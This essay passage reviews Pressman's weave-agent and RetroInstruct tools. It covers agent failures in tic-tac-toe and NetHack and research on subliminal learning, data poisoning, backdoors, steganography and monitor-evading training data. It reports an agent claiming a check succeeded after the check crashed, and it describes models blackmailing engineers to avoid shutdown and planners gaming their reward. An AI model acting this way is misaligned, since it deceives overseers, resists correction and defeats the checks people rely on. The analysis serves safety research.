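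Eight of the agent's eleven action blocks crashed, so the run was less impressive than its result. Six of them crashed because the model used the wrong name for the agent object when registering its function. The program's hint contributed to this mistake by using a different name from the one in the demonstration. In the first tick the model made the mistake three times in a row, despite being shown the error each time. Pressman had corrected the hint by January.

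Luck also played a large part. By the third tick, the opponent had two squares in the top row and needed only the top right corner to win. After two crashes, the agent fell back on a function that picks a free corner at random. Two corners were free, and it picked the one that blocked the row. This also gave the agent two ways to win on its next move, but in its next orientation it mentioned neither and didn't notice that the opponent was again one move from winning. Its next attempt crashed, and the one after that was an unrelated program for analysing a coded message, which may have come from an old block that the keyword search retrieved. The agent then used its random-corner function again. Only one corner was left, and taking it completed a diagonal.

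The evaluator's scores were a poor guide to which actions would work. Two of the actions that crashed scored about 69% "yes", while the winning one scored only 23%. The evaluator's question was about delegation, problem-solving and tool use, not whether the code would run. The tests were more useful, though their results conflicted at the end. The task's test correctly reported a win, but the agent's own test of its last move reported failure because it could no longer fetch the board.

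### Stuck against a wall

The latest dated record of the agent is *Weave-Agent gets stuck on a wall playing Nethack* (2025), a log from 19 January covering about 98 minutes. NetHack is a difficult dungeon game that draws its map in text characters. In it, the agent repeatedly pressed the key to move down while its character stood directly above a wall.

The agent reasoned that the game might need longer to process the key, or that the function that sent keys might be faulty. Over about 45 minutes, it raised the wait from 4 or 5 seconds to 15. A single tick could take about six minutes. By the end, the character had moved one square to the right and had a corridor beside it, but the agent was still pressing the key for down.

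The agent's tests couldn't correct the mistake because they contained the same mistake. They checked for the message "You move.", which NetHack doesn't print for an ordinary step, so they would have failed even after a successful move. The evaluator still answered "yes" at 76% when asked whether one of these expectations listed strong, concrete evidence of success or failure. Later the agent wrote a function to check whether its key presses were reaching the game. The function crashed, but the agent wrote in its next orientation that it had confirmed the key was sent. The evaluator answered "yes" at 91% when asked whether that orientation showed, among other things, high-quality reasoning.

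Weave-agent uses one model to write the actions, write the tests and score both, so its checks aren't independent. The same problem limits filters on synthetic data. More search wouldn't necessarily help, since it would select the text that the same evaluator scores highest. The agent could have tested its theory in one tick by pressing a different direction key.

### Tree search and later agents

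Tree search can help software agents when it has better information. In *SWE-Search* (2024), Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. One agent explores possible sequences of actions, a second scores each resulting state and explains the score in words, and a third stages a debate to choose between finished solutions. Across five models, the system solved 23% more problems than comparable agents without the search, a relative gain that would raise a 20% solve rate to about 25%.

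The result supports weave-agent only indirectly, because weave-agent searches at a different stage. SWE-Search can return to an earlier state of the code and try another action after seeing where the first one led. Weave compares drafts of a single block before the program runs any of them, so it can't use their effects to choose between them or undo an action that goes wrong. Weave-agent appears to have no published benchmark result, and the two logs are too few to give a success rate. Pressman may have continued the work after January 2025.

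Agents of 2026 mostly use the approach that Pressman argued against. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks of them as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". One of those tools is often a command line where the model can run any program it writes, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues describe the software around the model as central to the performance of coding agents, but say that people still build it by hand and that the effect of any one change is hard to isolate.

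The newer agents are far more capable. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes Claude Code working on a problem without interruption for 30 minutes or more. He also thinks this hands-off style produces worse code than the more closely supervised work of the previous autumn. He complains that models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local defence instead of fixing the cause. Weave-agent did much the same in NetHack when it kept lengthening the wait.

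## The argument that these tools serve alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on the goals and values that people intend. Pressman thinks his tools can help because they keep what a model learns in a form that people can read. Pressman makes the case in a few paragraphs of RetroInstruct's README. He starts from the replayable RLAIF run, where the saved texts are enough to repeat the training, and reasons roughly as follows:

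1. A developer can store a mind either as text or as weights, the numbers inside a network. Enough written thoughts, used as training data, produce a network that thinks them.
2. People can read the text but can't run it. A computer can run the weights, but people can hardly read them.
3. Developers should therefore alternate between the two as their models grow. They train on text, have the model write out what it has learned, inspect the writing, and train again.
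4. An AI system that aligns or improves itself should normally produce training data instead of new weights, unless the task requires online learning.

Suppose an agent spends a night teaching itself to draw better ASCII art. If it writes 5,000 training examples, its owner can read some of them, delete any that copy a living artist, and train on the rest. That kind of review would be much harder if the agent had directly changed millions of its own weights.

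### Is a corpus equivalent to a model?

Pressman calls the two forms equivalent in information, with qualifications. He writes that a corpus can produce "a mind (if not the mind)", and he equates the model only with the part of the corpus that it absorbed, in altered form. Nobody can identify that part by reading the corpus. An auditor reads much that the model may not have absorbed, and sees nothing of what the model had learned before this training.

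The gap can be large. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model can pick up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The researchers told a model to love wolves and had it write lists of numbers, then trained fresh copies of the model on such lists with LoRAs of different ranks (the rank is the length of the narrow side of the matrices B and A). When asked about favourite animals, the original model mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers. The copies did so in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

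The starting model matters too. Cloud and colleagues reported this "subliminal learning" in 2025 and found that it works only if both models start from the same weights, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The same lists could therefore change one model but not another.

So the first premise holds only in a weaker form. A corpus determines a model once the starting weights and the training procedure are also fixed, as they are when someone replays an RLAIF run on a copy of the original model. Pressman has since pointed to evidence that large models trained on data about the same world come to represent it in similar ways, but he accepts that models with similar representations can have very different goals. The purpose of an alignment audit is to identify a model's goals.

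### Does text capture enough?

Pressman answers the objection that text may leave out what people care about. He calls this an empirical question and offers two pieces of evidence. First, RLAIF can train a model to behave in specified ways using concepts that another network has learned. Second, image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce very specific pictures from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a text model computes from a prompt. He regards the pictures as showing what the embeddings contain.

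Both examples show that a lot of information gets through, but neither gives much evidence about values. If someone asks for an old fisherman mending a net, the generator adds hands, light and sea from its own training on images, so the picture can make the embedding look richer than it is. RLAIF's collapse to "yes" is also an example of a model learning something other than the principles a developer wrote down.

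Pressman looked for more direct evidence with BigVAE, a model he built in 2023 from two LoRAs on Mistral 7B. One LoRA, the encoder, compresses a span of 64 tokens (around 50 words) into a vector of 768 numbers. The other, the decoder, learns to rebuild the span from the vector. Pressman then froze the encoder and trained a new decoder to produce the encoded span and then the next 64 tokens. This decoder also received the preceding text as input. In the first version, averaging two vectors didn't work. He fixed this with a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the vectors close to a standard distribution.

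If a vector holds the meaning of a passage and not just its wording, it should adapt to a new context. Pressman encoded a first-person passage about enjoying a sudden downpour and decoded it inside a story about a girl walking her dog. Of the four results he posted, one had a torrential rain soak the girl and the dog, one had the girl get wet in a spring, and the other two featured a purplish field and a blinding sun. He had more success steering whole passages. Mixing in the average vector of his own prose made the model write in paragraphs, and gradually adding the vector of a chosen ending moved the text towards it. Another user found that the vectors neither steered nor rebuilt text well. Pressman said the results were a lower bound on what the method could do with a bigger budget.

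BigVAE is reasonable evidence that a short vector can encode the gist of a short passage. But it translates between text and vectors, while the audit in Pressman's third premise requires translating weights into text. BigVAE also provides no evidence about whether a corpus can convey a disposition, such as honesty under pressure.

### Documents that change a model's choices

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence on dispositions. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed mainly in their training text about AI. Two of them were also trained on synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of their training text. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

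The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Scenarios not covered |
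|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters most, because the model couldn't have memorised answers to those scenarios from the added documents. The benefit also persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, but lowered general benchmark scores by two to four points. Even that took 500 million tokens of synthetic text, far more than the 10,000 short passages in Easy Prose Repair Diffs.

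This strongly supports Pressman's idea of writing the documents a model should have learned from. The evidence is limited because a choice between two written options shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, not what the model itself would do over a long task. The documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. This complicates auditing training data by reading it, since somebody who had read both corpora would probably have predicted the opposite.

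Anthropic has reached a similar view of its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company mainly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil, and thought more training on synthetic stories of an AI acting ethically might be the best remedy.

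### What a reader can't see

Pressman also considers the possibility that models could use steganography, hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. He replies that this seems equivalent to watermarking, where a developer puts a hidden statistical signature into a model's output. So far, he writes, people can defeat watermarks by having a weaker model paraphrase the text.

Subliminal learning is a harder problem because it can happen without any model trying to hide anything. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which models trained on number lists from a model that preferred owls chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned models passed on their misalignment in the same way. Later work has found the effect in many other kinds of text, including eight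 new tasks in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

Gisler and colleagues tested whether subliminal learning also occurs with ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed. They told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase statements about other subjects, while a second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training a model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points compared with training on a neutral model's paraphrases. The rise was 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested, though *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result with tigers and a different model.

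The biased model did the paraphrasing in those experiments, so they don't refute Pressman, who wanted a different, weaker model to do it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing his reply. It found that a bias planted in a dataset survived after another model paraphrased every answer. The paraphraser was probably stronger than the model that wrote the answers, and a weaker one might have removed more of the bias. But paraphrasing is clearly not the general solution Pressman took it to be.

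Screening has similar weaknesses. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked a Claude model to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small model misaligned. It succeeded when given enough attempts and access to the monitor for practice. The researchers designed the experiment to favour the Claude model, so the result doesn't show how often such data would arise by accident.

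Clarke and colleagues found that an audit can fail even when it includes a test run. In one of their experiments, a model trained only on the suspect examples never answered in German. When the researchers added ordinary examples to the same data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a certain name appeared in the prompt. RetroInstruct's components are separate datasets for developers to combine, so besides testing each component alone, someone has to test a model trained on the final mixture. Unrelated data didn't produce the effect by itself, so the general text that MiniHF adds to small datasets is less of a worry.

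MiniHF's use of LoRAs is another concern. Nief and colleagues found that hidden traits typically don't transfer when training updates all the weights, but can transfer strongly with low-rank methods such as LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same finding. However, Nief and colleagues could usually make the effect fade by changing the instructions that came before the question.

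Pressman's fourth premise is weakest when an agent writes training data for itself, because the writer and the learner start from the same weights, and subliminal learning works best under that condition. RetroInstruct is safer in this respect when developers use Mixtral's text to train a different model. Readable data is still better than an unexplained change to the weights, because a reader can catch visible errors and bad advice. But a developer also needs to know which model wrote the data, test that model for unwanted traits, and test the new model after training.

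### Checks while an agent works

The weave-agent specification moves some of the checking to when the agent acts. Pressman argues that agents could be more reliable than chat assistants because people delegate tasks to them and don't wait for each reply. This leaves time for more computation per decision and for checks with outside tools, such as running tests on code. An agent with a known task also has fewer sensible next steps than a chat assistant, which has to be open to almost any request, so a program can stop the agent when it strays too far from the plan.

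He applies the same thinking to attacks. A system could pair a classifier, which labels what the agent is looking at, with a model that predicts what should happen next. If the classifier mistook a fake login page for a real one, the model would predict that a bank balance comes next, and its absence would expose the mistake, so an attacker would have to deceive both in compatible ways.

Backdoors are another reason for checks during sampling. Pressman cites an Anthropic paper in which backdoors survived safety training, and theoretical work suggesting that inspecting the weights may never reveal some of them. He is mainly concerned with malicious text from the open web, not with companies that sabotage their own models. Besides randomly flipping the evaluator's "yes" and "no", he proposes using models from different providers and adding noise to a network's internal signals. A backdoor that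 depends on an exact secret phrase might fail under noise that leaves ordinary judgements intact. The specification contains no tests of these proposals.

Pressman describes instrumental values as "priors over plans". People value money, for example, largely because plans that involve money tend to work. On this view, aligning an agent's values mainly means aligning its planner, which he thinks has three requirements. The evaluator must have good representations of human values. Whatever writes the evaluation questions must resist Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. The agent must also have an ethical prior, so that it rarely proposes unethical actions.

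The ethical prior is important because an imperfect evaluator accepts fewer harmful plans when fewer are proposed. Suppose an evaluator accepts every harmless plan and 1% of harmful ones. If 10% of the proposed plans are harmful, about one accepted plan in 900 will be harmful. If only 0.1% are harmful, the figure falls to about one in 100,000 with the same evaluator.

### When the planner games the evaluator

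All of this depends on the evaluator, which made the same mistakes as the agent in NetHack. Using models from different providers would help, though models trained on largely the same web text probably share some errors.

Extra computation can make this worse. Suppose one draft in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and gets a near-perfect score. A search over 72 independent drafts, the budget for most of weave-agent's blocks, has about a 7% chance of finding such a draft. A search over 5,000 has a 99% chance, and it will pick that draft over one that does the task properly. More search per decision therefore improves safety only while the evaluator is good enough that the search is unlikely to exploit its flaws.

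By November 2025, Pressman said he had spent most of his reinforcement learning work on weave-agent trying to prevent the agent from gaming its reward. In his experience, this gaming starts as a tic, such as repeating the word "yes" now and then, and grows into a strategy. Developers can sometimes stop the strategy by removing the tic, but he calls this a "baby gate" because a clever enough planner will notice that tampering with its reward is easier than doing the task. He suggests training agents first on tasks with checkable results, where cheating at one step spoils the rest of the plan. He hopes they would learn to avoid easy rewards as most people learn to avoid heroin. He gives an 80% chance that a general agent would turn out this way, partly because the problem appears so early that developers can't build useful agents without solving it.

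He has made a related point about interpretability methods, which try to read a model's internal states. If developers train a model to stop showing signs of a bad behaviour on such a test, it may learn to disguise the signs and keep the behaviour. He thinks the outcome depends on how easily the model can disguise its thinking without impairing it, and on how strongly training still rewards the behaviour. He also thinks people who train this way almost never have a good reason to expect it to work. The same reasoning applies to his own text audits. If developers repeatedly use an audit to choose a model's training texts, they will favour texts that pass the audit, whatever else those texts teach. They would need to keep some tests out of the training loop altogether.

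### Pressman's view of the larger risks

Pressman distrusts single estimates of the probability of "doom" because they combine very different outcomes, though he has sometimes given 12% in private. He gives less than a 1% chance that an AI will turn everything into something worthless, such as paperclips, partly because language models learn human concepts from text. He takes engineered organisms that destroy the biosphere more seriously, along with autonomous weapons and cheap machine labour that leave states with little reason to invest in people.

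He also thinks delay is dangerous. He estimates around a 15% chance that a nuclear war would permanently end industrial civilisation during a 30-year pause in AI development. He argues that this risk is worse than a 10% chance of being killed and replaced by AI successors, provided they were enough like people to build a future worth having. People who reject that trade, as many would, have less reason to welcome tools that speed up work on agents.

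An obvious objection is that Pressman's tools mainly advance capabilities, though no named critic appears to have made it. Data that teaches a model to plan or repair text makes it more useful to everyone, including people who skip the audits. The specification partly answers this on the grounds that people can't trust agents that make things up or stray from their task, so reliability is a step towards safety. This answer covers honest mistakes, but reliability would also make an agent with bad goals more effective. People could equally use the method to write documents about badly behaved AI, although these had a much smaller effect than documents about well-behaved AI in Tice and colleagues' experiment.
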